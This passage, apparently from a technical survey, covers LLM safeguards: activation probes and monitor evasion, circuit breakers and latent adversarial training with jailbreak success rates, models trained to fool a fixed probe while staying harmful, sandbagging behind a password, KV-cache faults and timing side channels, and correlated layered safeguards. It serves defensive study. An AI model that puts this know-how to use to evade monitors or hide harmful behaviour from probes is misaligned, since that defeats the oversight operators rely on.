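A probe can use what the protected model has already computed about a request's meaning, while a guard model has to interpret the request from scratch. This should help most with encoded requests, which the guard is often less able to decode. Kramár and colleagues cite work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended better than language models against cipher-based attacks.

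However, the benefit may come mostly from using the same model and less from having the original activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They gave four open models questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, with a hint about the answer the user wanted. A monitor then had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small set of weights added to the model after it had answered, so it could use the whole stored conversation and was more powerful than a linear probe.

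The researchers trained one monitor on activations from the original conversation and others on activations from altered versions of it. They paraphrased the question in one version, merged all the messages into one in another, and added a system message in a third. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Activations used | Score across the four models |
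|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same words in a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same conversation with an added system message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.87–0.91 |

The original activations always did best, but by at most 0.014 over the strongest alternative, including on a second task about prompt injection. The advantage was often larger when a paraphrase would have changed whether the hint mattered. Every version used activations from the protected model, so the small gap does not mean that an unrelated guard would have done as well. Running the exact tokens through the model again to recreate the original activations gave nearly the same accuracy. A provider that logs token IDs could therefore apply a new monitor to old conversations.

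A monitor can also extract more information from the model by adding an instruction before probing its activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a method that copies the KV cache after the user's message, adds a short instruction to classify the request, and applies a probe to the resulting activations. The instruction is then discarded, so it never appears in the conversation. The model has to process only the few added tokens. Earlier work found that such instructions help probes handle unfamiliar data.

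Probes can be useful when the text reveals little. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception and sabotage by models, probes outperformed every text monitor that received only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. But the study warns that false positives could be a problem in real use, and that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs. If a model believes a user's false claim that a list of stolen passwords is invented test data, its activations may contain no sign of wrongdoing.

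A low score from an activation monitor means only that the activations did not resemble the harmful examples in the training data closely enough to cross a threshold. Attackers can also evade these monitors. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers with a local copy of the model can prepare such attacks without the provider observing them.

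### Changing the model through its activations

A probe detects harm without changing the model. Several other methods use activations to train the model to be less likely to produce a harmful reply.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model to lose track of a harmful reply while writing it. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its activations with those of the model in training:

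rerouting loss = max(0, cosine(new activations, original activations)), on harmful text

retain loss = distance between new and original activations, on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations were (3, 4) and the new ones were (4, −3), the cosine would be 0, and the loss would not change the activations any further. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses.

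This differs from ordinary refusal training, which mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. For models that already refuse, Zou and colleagues often remove the harmful request from the training examples and keep only the answer, so the model learns to break off a harmful answer however it began. They also add refusals to the harmless set so that the model keeps its ability to refuse.

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by disturbing its activations during training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps:

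1. Find a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful reply as likely as possible.
2. Adjust the model's weights so that it refuses even with that change in place.

Limiting the size of the disturbance δ keeps it from overwriting the request. The researchers apply δ at four layers and only to the prompt's tokens. Activations can change smoothly, so software can calculate a damaging δ directly, whereas finding damaging text means trying many combinations of tokens. On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2, a text-based form of adversarial training, on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

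Both studies tested Llama 3 8B, and the table shows attack success rates before and after each kind of training.

| Attack | Before, Zou | Circuit breakers | Before, Sheshadri | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Attacker supplies the opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 48.8% | 6.8% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 18.7% | 7.5% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
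| Software optimises added text | 44.5% | 2.5% | 19.7% | 0.9% |

The two "before" columns describe the same model but differ by up to 36 points because the studies used different requests and graders, so the table cannot show which method is better. Both methods greatly reduced the figures in the table while slightly reducing general ability. Circuit breakers lowered a conversation score from 8.05 to 8.00, and latent adversarial training lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also combined their method with training that disturbs the input embeddings, so the gains on Llama 3 do not come from disturbing the later activations alone.

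Neither method stopped every jailbreak. Sheshadri and colleagues still found some by hand, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) cites evidence that gradually escalating conversations are highly effective against circuit breakers. Each turn in such a conversation may closely resemble the harmless text whose activations the training preserved.

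### Training against a probe that keeps changing

A probe can itself supply the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) penalises a model whenever a token's score rises above −1:

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × change on harmless text

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, while a token with a score of −2 adds nothing. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

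If the probe stays fixed during training, the model learns to avoid the probe's penalty without changing its behaviour. Suppose harm shows up in two numbers of the activation vector, but the probe uses only the first. Training can lower the first number and leave the second unchanged, so the probe's score indicates no harm while the reply stays harmful. In the experiments, the penalty fell to zero, but the average harmfulness of replies stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

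The researchers then refitted the probe after every update to the model to track these shifts. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the model kept at least 95% of its general ability. When Qwen3 14B was under pressure to lie, the same method raised its share of honest answers from 47% to between 63% and 75%. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in the activations almost as well as before, so the training had not hidden them from later monitoring.

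The replies were less satisfactory. One model answered a request for bomb instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. At most 1% of the responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many were broken text, because the loss penalises harmful activations but does not specify a good answer. If the probe misjudged a legitimate question, the user might get nonsense with no explanation. On one model, preference training on written answers held up better than probe training against optimised text, but worse against supplied openings. None of the test attacks specifically targeted the probe training.

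To make monitoring harder to predict, Aremu and colleagues fine-tune a model so that its activations line up with a secret direction whenever a response breaks a policy, and the monitor checks for that direction. Attackers who don't know the direction have to practise on copies of the model that use different ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, such attacks evaded each earlier monitor in the comparison at least 79% of the time, and the secret direction cut the evasion rate by more than half.

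### When the caller supplies embeddings

All the input checks in earlier sections require the request to be text or token IDs. If an interface accepts embedding vectors instead, a caller can choose values that match no row of the model's embedding table. Such an input has no exact text equivalent, so a text filter cannot reliably inspect it and the provider cannot re-tokenise it.

A provider could convert each vector to the nearest token and filter the resulting text, but the model might respond quite differently to the original vectors. A stricter rule is to accept only vectors that exactly match a row of the embedding table. The provider can then recover the token IDs and check them as usual, but customers can no longer use prompts they have optimised as vectors, which is the main reason to supply vectors at all. If the provider accepts arbitrary vectors, an exchange classifier could still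 judge the reply, and a probe could still read the activations, though these might be unlike any in its training data.

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against attacks of this kind. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6%, which was the highest remaining rate for that model among the ten test conditions. On Mistral 7B, it fell from 92.1% to 15.7%. The researchers call this threat model unrealistically strong, which is fair for a service that accepts only text. Images give ordinary users a weaker form of the same access, because many models convert them into vectors without using the vocabulary. In separate tests, circuit breakers also helped a model that accepts images resist manipulated images.

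### When the user holds the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the probe or the filters, and can also supply embeddings, change activations and edit the weights.

| Access | Input filter | Activation probe | Training through activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent to a hosted model | Checks the request | Runs on every token | Remains in place |
| Embeddings sent to a hosted model | Has no exact text to check | Runs, but on unfamiliar activations | Remains in place |
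| Downloaded weights | Optional for the user | Optional for the user | Remains until the user changes the weights |

Safety training that targets activations changes the model's weights, so copies of the model keep it, but it may only block an ability that the model still has. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested this with a model that answered questions well only when given a password. After circuit breaking, a form of this training, none of the methods tested, including fine-tuning, recovered much of the ability without the password. With the password, the model still performed almost as well as the original, and removing the small set of weights that circuit breaking had added undid the extra protection. A developer can merge such weights into the rest of the model before release so that they can't be removed separately, but merging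 doesn't erase the ability.

Models trained against updated probes withstood a common form of tampering, in which an edit to the weights suppresses the activation direction that leads to refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that this edit raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the probe-trained models by only −0.03 to 0.07. The probe-trained models hardly ever refuse explicitly, so the edit had little to remove. The result does not show how they would respond to further training on harmful examples.

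## Stored internal state shared between requests

The safeguards described so far rely on the model computing its internal state from the current request. To save work, servers often reuse state from earlier requests. When a request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server can load the keys and values it stored for the earlier request instead of computing them again. This technique, called prefix caching, can work across customers, so one customer's request can affect the internal state used for another customer's request, or its response time.

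### How a server finds stored state

vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default. It gives each full block a cache key, which is a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's cache key. With H as the hash function, Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the chain as

cache key_0 = H(tokens of block 0)

cache key_j = H(cache key_(j−1), tokens of block j)

The chain is necessary because the same sentence has different keys and values after a different opening. For each new request, the server

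1. computes the cache keys of the full blocks in order;
2. looks them up from the start and stops at the first one it does not have;
3. loads the stored state for the blocks it found;
4. runs the model on the remaining tokens, stores any new full blocks and generates the reply.

Suppose two people use a travel assistant whose instructions take 40 tokens. The first two blocks contain the first 32 of those tokens, so they match for both people. The third block contains the last eight instruction tokens and the first eight tokens of the question, so it matches only if both questions begin with the same eight tokens.

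Addagada found that reusing the stored state for 2,119 tokens on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters cut the time to the first token of the reply from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. Reuse skips computing the activations for those tokens, which an activation probe on the input would need. An operator who uses such a probe therefore has to store its scores with the stored blocks or give up some of the time saved.

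### What has to match besides the tokens

Large services often add a shared store so that one server can load state that another computed. If the two servers have different settings, identical tokens are not enough for correct reuse.

| What must match | Why |
|---|---|
| Tokens, from the start | Each token's state depends on all the tokens before it |
| Model weights | An updated model computes different keys and values from the same text |
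| Adapter | These extra weights, which specialise a shared model for a task or customer, also change the keys and values |
| Weight precision | Rounding the weights to fewer bits changes the results slightly |
| Storage format | A server may misinterpret numbers that another server stored in a different format |
| Permission to share | State can be correct for a request and still reveal another customer's text |

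Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, reduce these conditions to two rules. For tokens x and two configurations c₁ and c₂,

if state(x, c₁) ≠ state(x, c₂), then cache key(x, c₁) ≠ cache key(x, c₂)

if c₁ and c₂ may not share, then cache key(x, c₁) ≠ cache key(x, c₂)

In a source code review, three programs that connect vLLM to a shared store all left the adapter, weight version, weight precision and sharing permission out of the cache key. vLLM has this information, but it passes these programs little more than the tokens, the model's name and the storage format. In SGLang, another serving program, the items missing from the key included the storage format.

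### Wrong answers without an attacker

To measure the damage, Song and colleagues had one server fill the store and another, with a different configuration, send the same prompts. In most of the tests, the model had to classify a review as positive or negative. For the adapter and weight-version tests, they trained pairs of models to give opposite labels.

| What differed | Model size | Accuracy with its own state | Accuracy with the other server's state |
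|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Not stated | 94% | 64% |
| Weight version | 0.5 billion | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Weight version | 32 billion | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Weight precision | 7 billion | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Storage format | 0.5 to 14 billion | 94.5–97.5% | About 47% |

The difference for the 32-billion-parameter model could be due to chance. A mismatch in storage format reduced accuracy on reasoning questions to zero. With a different kind of mismatch, the data never finished loading, so the request stalled.

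Models with opposite labels are close to a worst case for sharing state. When a base model and its instruction-tuned version shared state on 18 of 20 prompts, accuracy stayed at 94%. But if two versions disagree, even a little wrong state can lower accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when a quarter of the cached text had state from the wrong adapter, and it fell no further when the researchers replaced the rest.

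How often this happens depends on how often servers read from the shared store. In a test with four servers and two weight precisions, about 10% of requests received state from the wrong configuration when the service spread requests evenly, but almost none did when it kept sending similar requests to the same server. The risk is greatest during an update, because a newly started server's own cache is empty. In a test of this case, all 100 requests received state from the old model version, and accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% with the fix described next.

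### Adding the configuration to the cache key

The fix adds a hash of the configuration's description to the cache key. The main difficulty is that servers may number their adapters differently, so adapter 3 on one may be adapter 5 on another. The description must therefore use identifiers that mean the same thing on every server. The program that looks up state must also use the same description as the program that stores it, or the server will never find its own entries.

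On SGLang, the researchers identify an adapter by a hash of its contents. SGLang's own method uses the adapter's name and file path, and it did not detect an adapter whose file had been replaced. The researchers' fix for vLLM uses only the adapter's name, so it seems to have the same weakness.

In the tests, the fix eliminated every case of wrong reuse and preserved correct reuse. Any delay it added was too small to distinguish from normal variation. The larger drawback is storage, because the server can no longer share one copy between incompatible configurations. With four configurations, the store grew from 214 to 856 megabytes. When the researchers held storage constant and the separate copies no longer fitted, the time to the first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds.

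Song and colleagues also wrote a test that changes one setting at a time and reports an error if the stored state changes but the cache key does not. The test can only check settings that someone has listed. Their runtime tests on vLLM used version 0.9.2, which is many releases old, so operators should run such a test on their own version.

### One altered bit in a shared block

A cache key can be correct while the data stored under it is damaged. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, studied the effect of changing a single bit in a block that many requests share. An attacker running programs on the same graphics card might cause such a change through Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. The researchers instead made the changes in software, in a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters running on vLLM. All requests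 began with the same 96 tokens, and they altered one stored number at a time, at 30 randomly chosen positions.

The table shows results for one of the two bits tested, covering requests that the model answered correctly before the change. Results for the other bit were nearly the same.

| Task | Replies that changed | Replies that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
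| Programming problems | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

The trivia scoring counted some reworded answers as wrong. After reading the answers themselves, the researchers put the harmful share at 47%. The instructions in a fourth task prohibited medical advice. With 11 of the 30 changes, the model refused as required but then made a medical claim, though only on two of the 100 requests.

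In the researchers' earlier work, a changed bit affected only requests that used the shared block, and the effect did not fade over 100 requests. New conversations are more exposed than ongoing ones, because an ongoing conversation can reuse state computed from its earlier messages before the bit changed. Nearly all the harm was to answers on questions that the model already sometimes got wrong. These made up 11% of the trivia questions and accounted for all the wrong trivia answers.

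If a damaged block serves 10,000 requests and 3.8% of the replies become wrong, that makes 380 wrong replies. The researchers' earlier work proposed storing a checksum with each block and verifying it before each use. The check detected all 120 injected changes with no false positives. It would normally limit the damage to a single batch of requests, which means about one wrong reply for a batch of 32.

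Nobody has yet shown a physical attack that changes a bit in a long-lived shared block. Error-correcting memory, which some cloud providers leave off by default, would turn most such changes into detectable errors. vLLM's developers declined a patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. But a checksum adds little overhead and would also detect accidental memory faults.

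### Why text filters miss these faults

A wrong or damaged cache entry does not change the request's characters or token IDs. The server loads the faulty numbers after the input filter has finished, so decoding or re-tokenising the request cannot reveal the fault. The reply is usually fluent, and Yamamoto and Matsuura found that harmful replies looked like ordinary mistakes. An output filter could still block a prohibited medical claim, but it cannot detect that "positive" should have been "negative".

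The two kinds of fault also need different checks. A checksum doesn't detect state computed with the wrong adapter, because nothing altered that state after the server stored it. Including the full configuration in the cache key doesn't help detect a changed bit either.

### Response time can reveal another customer's text

Prefix caching can leak information even when every entry is correct. A reply starts sooner if the server already has the state for the beginning of the request. If that state came from another customer, the faster response reveals that someone else sent a request with the same beginning.

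Because vLLM matches whole blocks, an attacker has to guess 16 tokens correctly before the response gets any faster. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a block has about 10^83 possible contents, far too many to guess. But many applications use standard forms, such as "Show transactions for account" followed by a number. An attacker who knows the form only has to guess the number, and an eight-digit number has 10^8 possibilities. Larger blocks do not prevent an attacker from checking whether one particular account number is in the cache, which Addagada points out takes a single correct guess.

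Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the time difference behind this leak is clearest with long shared texts, large models and lightly loaded servers. On a busy server, waiting times hide it. They also report that OpenAI limits cache sharing to a single organisation and Anthropic to a single workspace, so the remaining leak on those services would be between users in the same organisation or workspace. vLLM has no such separation by default.

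vLLM does offer an optional salt, a value that goes into the first block's cache key so that only requests with the same salt can match. But the connecting programs that Song and colleagues examined do not pass the salt to the shared store. In their test, an observer on a different server could identify which of 100 candidate prompts a salted customer had sent 93% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. A newer version of SGLang keeps salted requests apart in both caches.

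### Full isolation

The simplest defence gives each customer separate cache entries. In Addagada's system, KVGov, the server derives each customer's salt from a secret:

salt = HMAC(secret, customer's identity)

cache key_0 = H(salt, tokens of block 0)

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret. Since every later cache key depends on the first one, no block matches across customers. Computing the salt takes about a microsecond. The main drawback is that customers can no longer share state for common instructions.

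Addagada proposes adding the salt only where private text begins, so that customers can still share the instructions before it. He estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved by caching, but he has not tested it. His claim that this leaves no signal between customers seems too strong, because an outsider could still detect that the shared instructions are in the cache. Elsewhere in the paper, he counts recovering such instructions as theft.

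### Selective sharing

Three other systems share some entries and isolate the rest. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeKV, which makes every new block private at first. A background detector then checks the blocks for personal information, and the server shares only those that pass. The detector starts with fixed patterns, then uses a small language model, and sends uncertain cases to the main model. In tests, the patterns identified 37–39% of cases correctly and the small model about 97%. On longer prompts where the context mattered, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%, while a large model stayed above 90%.

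SafeKV also stops sharing a block if its pattern of use looks suspicious. However, the paper describes the warning sign in two opposite ways, as a rise in the number of users per match in one section and as a low number in another.

CacheSolidarity, the system from Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses text without analyzing its meaning. Suppose one customer sends a standard letter followed by "Dear Ana", and a second sends the same letter followed by "Dear Ben". The second customer can reuse the letter, but the server flags the point where the two texts diverge. If a third customer then sends the letter followed by "Dear Ana", the server reuses the letter but not the block with the name.

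The system still doesn't protect private text in the first block, and it doesn't protect private text elsewhere if the first other customer to use the letter guesses it correctly. Pennas and colleagues estimate that an attacker could recover about 3% of prompts on the first guess, but someone who only wants to confirm one particular name needs just a single guess.

*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes only the sensitive tokens and shares the stored state for the passages between them. In one dataset, sensitive tokens made up 0.2% of the prompts. Sharing a passage that follows a removed name breaks the rule that all earlier tokens must match, so the server recomputes the state for the tokens that depend most on the missing context. The rest of the shared state was still computed with the name present. The paper's privacy tests cover what an attacker can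 learn from whether reuse occurs, but not whether the name could influence another customer's replies.

### Timing controls and how the defences compare

An operator can also keep full sharing and add random delays. Chu and colleagues object that attackers can repeat their requests until they can detect the timing difference between cached and uncached replies despite the noise. To hide the difference reliably, the server might have to make fast replies about as slow as the slowest uncached ones, which would remove most of the benefit of caching.

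| Defence | Protection | Speed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | No matches between customers | First token 2.3–38.9% later than with full sharing | Every cache applies the separation |
| KVGov with a later salt | Not tested | An estimated 93% of the time saving kept | The operator knows where private text begins |
| SafeKV | Attackers could not reliably detect a match in over 94% of attempts | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of isolation | The detector recognises private text |
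| CacheSolidarity | 96.1% of prompts protected | Up to 30% lower latency than isolation | The first other user does not guess correctly |
| CachePrune | No marked tokens recovered directly; the meaning of 6.4% inferred from context | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing | The detector marks all sensitive text |
| Random delays | One simulated attack fell from 100% to 0.3%; another stayed at 100% | Not measured | Repeated requests do not cancel out the noise |

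The speed figures have different baselines. Wu and colleagues compared CachePrune with a server that shared nothing between requests, even between those from the same customer, so its gain looks larger than it would against ordinary isolation. Pennas and colleagues tested CacheSolidarity against their own version of SafeKV. Most of those tests ran SafeKV's detector on the same graphics card as the main model, which slowed SafeKV down. Protection was nearly equal, at 96.1% for CacheSolidarity and 97.0% for SafeKV.

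The results for random delays are also weak evidence. In Addagada's simulation, the second attack could read directly whether an entry was in the cache, so delays could not have affected it.

Full isolation is safer for medical or legal services, and Pennas and colleagues themselves call it the only reliable approach when no leak is acceptable. Selective sharing makes more sense where most of each prompt is public and an occasional leak would do little harm.

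### Models that pass on internal state

Machines can also send each other stored state. Some services process the prompt on one machine and generate the reply on another, which requires sending the keys and values across. DroidSpeak (Song et al.) reuses this state between different models with the same architecture. If agents communicated this way, a filter that inspects their messages would have no text to check.

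An inspector could require the sender to include the token IDs. The inspector could then decode and filter the text, run a sample of it through the sender's model, and compare the result with the state that arrived. Checking all of it this way would cancel the time saved by sharing the state, and the comparison has to allow for small rounding differences between machines.

Without the token IDs, the inspector might try to reconstruct the text. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered exact prompts from the internal state of one layer, but their method would need adapting to stored keys and values. It also assumes that the state came from real text. A malicious sender could construct state that no text would produce, just as a caller could supply arbitrary embedding vectors. An inspector could treat a failed reconstruction as a reason to reject the message.

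Signed records of the sender's model, adapter and settings would help the receiver avoid incompatible state, and a signed checksum would reveal changes made in transit, but neither would show that the content is harmless. The receiving model's replies and tool calls are still text, so output filters and limits on tools can work as usual.

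## What several safeguards achieve together

Every safeguard described so far misses some attacks, so operators run several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how often the safeguards miss the same attacks.

### Two safeguards that each miss 10%

Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a system with two safeguards, and each safeguard misses 100 of them. If the misses are independent, the second safeguard misses 10% of the 100 attacks that got past the first, so ten attacks (1%) get past both. If both safeguards miss the same 100 attacks, all 100 get past both, as many as would get past the first safeguard alone.

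Most real pairs fall between these extremes, and correlation measures where. If the safeguards miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both miss with probability J, the correlation is

ρ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The numerator is the excess over what independence predicts. The denominator is the product of the two standard deviations, because a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Solving for J gives

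J = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5,

J = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

The second safeguard still stops nearly half of the attacks that get past the first, but 55 get through instead of the 10 expected if the two safeguards failed independently.

A shared blind spot can produce a correlation this high. Suppose 5% of attacks are in a language that neither safeguard can process, so both miss all of them. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks overall, it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. Even if those misses are independent, both safeguards miss about 5.3% of all attacks, and nearly all of these are in that language.

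### False positives when any safeguard can block

If any safeguard can block a request, a harmless request gets through only when all of them allow it. For independent safeguards with false positive rates f₁ to f_k, the combined rate is

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_k)

Five safeguards that each flag 0.2% of harmless requests would together flag about 1%, or 10,000 per million.

Two safeguards work best together when they miss different attacks but wrongly flag the same harmless requests. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and they are independent, together they flag 1.99% of harmless requests. If their false positives have a correlation of 0.5, they flag about 1.5%, because more of their mistakes fall on the same requests.

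An operator can also require more than one safeguard to flag a request before blocking it. The table shows the effect for three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless requests.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can block | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

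*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) tested majority voting on models that grade other models' answers. Injected text changed the verdict of one small model in 73.8% of attempts, but changed the majority verdict of seven different models in only 19.3%. Some of that improvement may come from stronger models outvoting the weak one. The usual mathematical argument for majority voting assumes that each voter is right more than half the time, so it doesn't apply to the small model.

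### How often real safeguards miss the same attacks

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run and measured how often they missed the same actions. One safeguard was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test used 560 actions that should have been blocked.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
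|---|---|---|---|
| Two language model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges come close to the example above, with a correlation of about 0.43. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent safeguards:

n = log J / log g

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The example pair with a correlation of 0.5 is worth 1.26 safeguards. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, two judges were worth 1.22–1.44 safeguards, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.86–2.09. Using judges from different vendors made little difference, and a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth 1.26 safeguards.

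A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the system. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but added nothing to a system that already had three judges, because the judges had caught those cases or the system could stop them without the rules. Independence from other safeguards is also not enough if a safeguard does not cover the relevant actions. The standard rules did not cover cloud services and similar systems, and they missed 52.9% of the actions involving them.

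Yang did not detect a correlation between the rules and the judges, but the sample was too small to establish independence. On a set of commands from another team, the rule-and-judge pairs were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these tests, but an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used attacks designed against each safeguard. They protected Vicuna 7B, an older open model, with seven safeguards, including a guard model, two activation probes and a filter for unlikely text. The guard model provided most of the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. When they attacked the six separately, 47% of the harmful requests succeeded against all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% succeeded. The strongest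 of the six let through 65% by itself, so the other five added little.

Part of the gap between 47% and 57% may come from chance, since a request is excluded from the 47% if any of the six separate attacks happens to fail. But the formula for J also assumes that both safeguards check the same input. In this system, one safeguard added a system prompt that encouraged refusal and another made altered copies of the request, so the assembled system processed text that no separate test had covered.

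The effect on harmless requests was worse. The assembled system refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused in at least one test, fewer than the 81 expected if the safeguards had refused prompts independently, because their refusals overlapped. The other 23 were refused only when the safeguards ran together. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer such prompts, but an operator cannot calculate the final false positive rate from separate tests if one safeguard changes what another receives.

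### Why misses coincide

Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on the unprotected model, and the average correlation between the successes of two runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. A high correlation between two safeguards therefore does not by itself show that they share a design fault.

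Safeguards that share training data can have the same blind spots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of classifiers trained on English that miss Hindi written in Latin letters. If the input and output filters both have this weakness, multiplying their English miss rates makes the system look safer than it is for Indian users. Models from the same family can also make the same mistakes, so an attack that works on the protected model may also work on a judge model from the same maker.

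A shared tokeniser can have a similar effect. If two guards both split "atable" into "at" and "able", both must recognise "table" even though its first letter is in a different token from the rest. Shared normalisation affects even guards with different tokenisers, because they all receive the same altered text. If a component has already turned "2²" into "22", no later guard can recover the exponent.

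Using different kinds of evidence can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues compared an activation probe with two separate text classifiers, all trained on data from the same source. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits Yang's result for rules and judges, though neither study shows that the difference in method was the cause.

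### An order for 25 posters

Safeguards can also fail together when one component relies on another's approval. For example, say a print shop's assistant is allowed to order up to 50 posters without asking a manager. A customer types "Please print 5² posters", meaning 25.

| Stage | Form of the data | What the check establishes | What goes to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order check | Typed characters | 5² is 25, which is within the limit | "5²", marked as approved |
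| NFKC normalisation | Characters | No check | "52", still marked as approved |
| Token check | Token IDs | The sequence is canonical and has no forged markers | The tokens for "52" |
| Tool check | Function call | The quantity is a whole number and the order has approval | An order for 52 posters |
| Output filter | Reply text | "Your posters are on order" breaks no rule | The same reply |

The shop prints 52 posters, two more than the limit and 27 more than the customer wanted. Every check was correct for the form it inspected. The approval was for "5²", but the software applied it to "52".

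The formula for joint misses cannot predict this failure, because it uses each safeguard's separate miss rate and each of these checks worked correctly. Another order check on the typed characters would also approve the request. The shop needs a check that compares the quantity in the function call with the limit.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases where a later component accepts an earlier one's output without checking it. Schwarz recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until a component classifies it again. He also warns that a cache can return untrusted content without a new check. His tests of commercial models support his description of the problem, but he had not yet tested his proposed defence.

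### Parallel checks and cascades

In a parallel arrangement, every safeguard checks the request and any of them can block it, so an attack has to get past all of them. In a cascade, the second safeguard checks only the requests that the first one flags, so an attack that the first one misses never reaches the second.

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the score from an activation probe:

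- if the score is at or below τ₁, allow the request;
- if it is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask a language model and use its verdict;
- if it is at or above τ₂, block the request.

Let a be the share of attacks at or below τ₁, e the share between the thresholds, and m the share of those escalated attacks that the language model misses. Then

miss rate = a + e × m

Suppose the probe clears 2% of attacks, escalates 60% and blocks 38%, and the language model misses 5% of the escalated ones. The cascade then misses 5% of all attacks, made up of the 2% that the probe cleared and the 3% that the language model missed. Even with a perfect language model, the cascade would still miss 2%, because the language model never receives the attacks that the probe cleared. In a parallel arrangement, the language model might also catch some of those.

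The advantage of a cascade is its cost. With c₁ and c₂ as the costs of the two stages,

cost per request = c₁ + share of all requests escalated × c₂

With a lower τ₁, the first stage clears fewer attacks but sends more harmless requests to the second. This increases computation more than false positives, since the second stage can still allow those requests. The first stage can therefore flag many more requests than a safeguard that blocks on its own.

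Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers, the first about a third of the size of the second and using about a third of the compute. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage, so reducing the first stage's compute was the best way to save more.

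### Anthropic's production system

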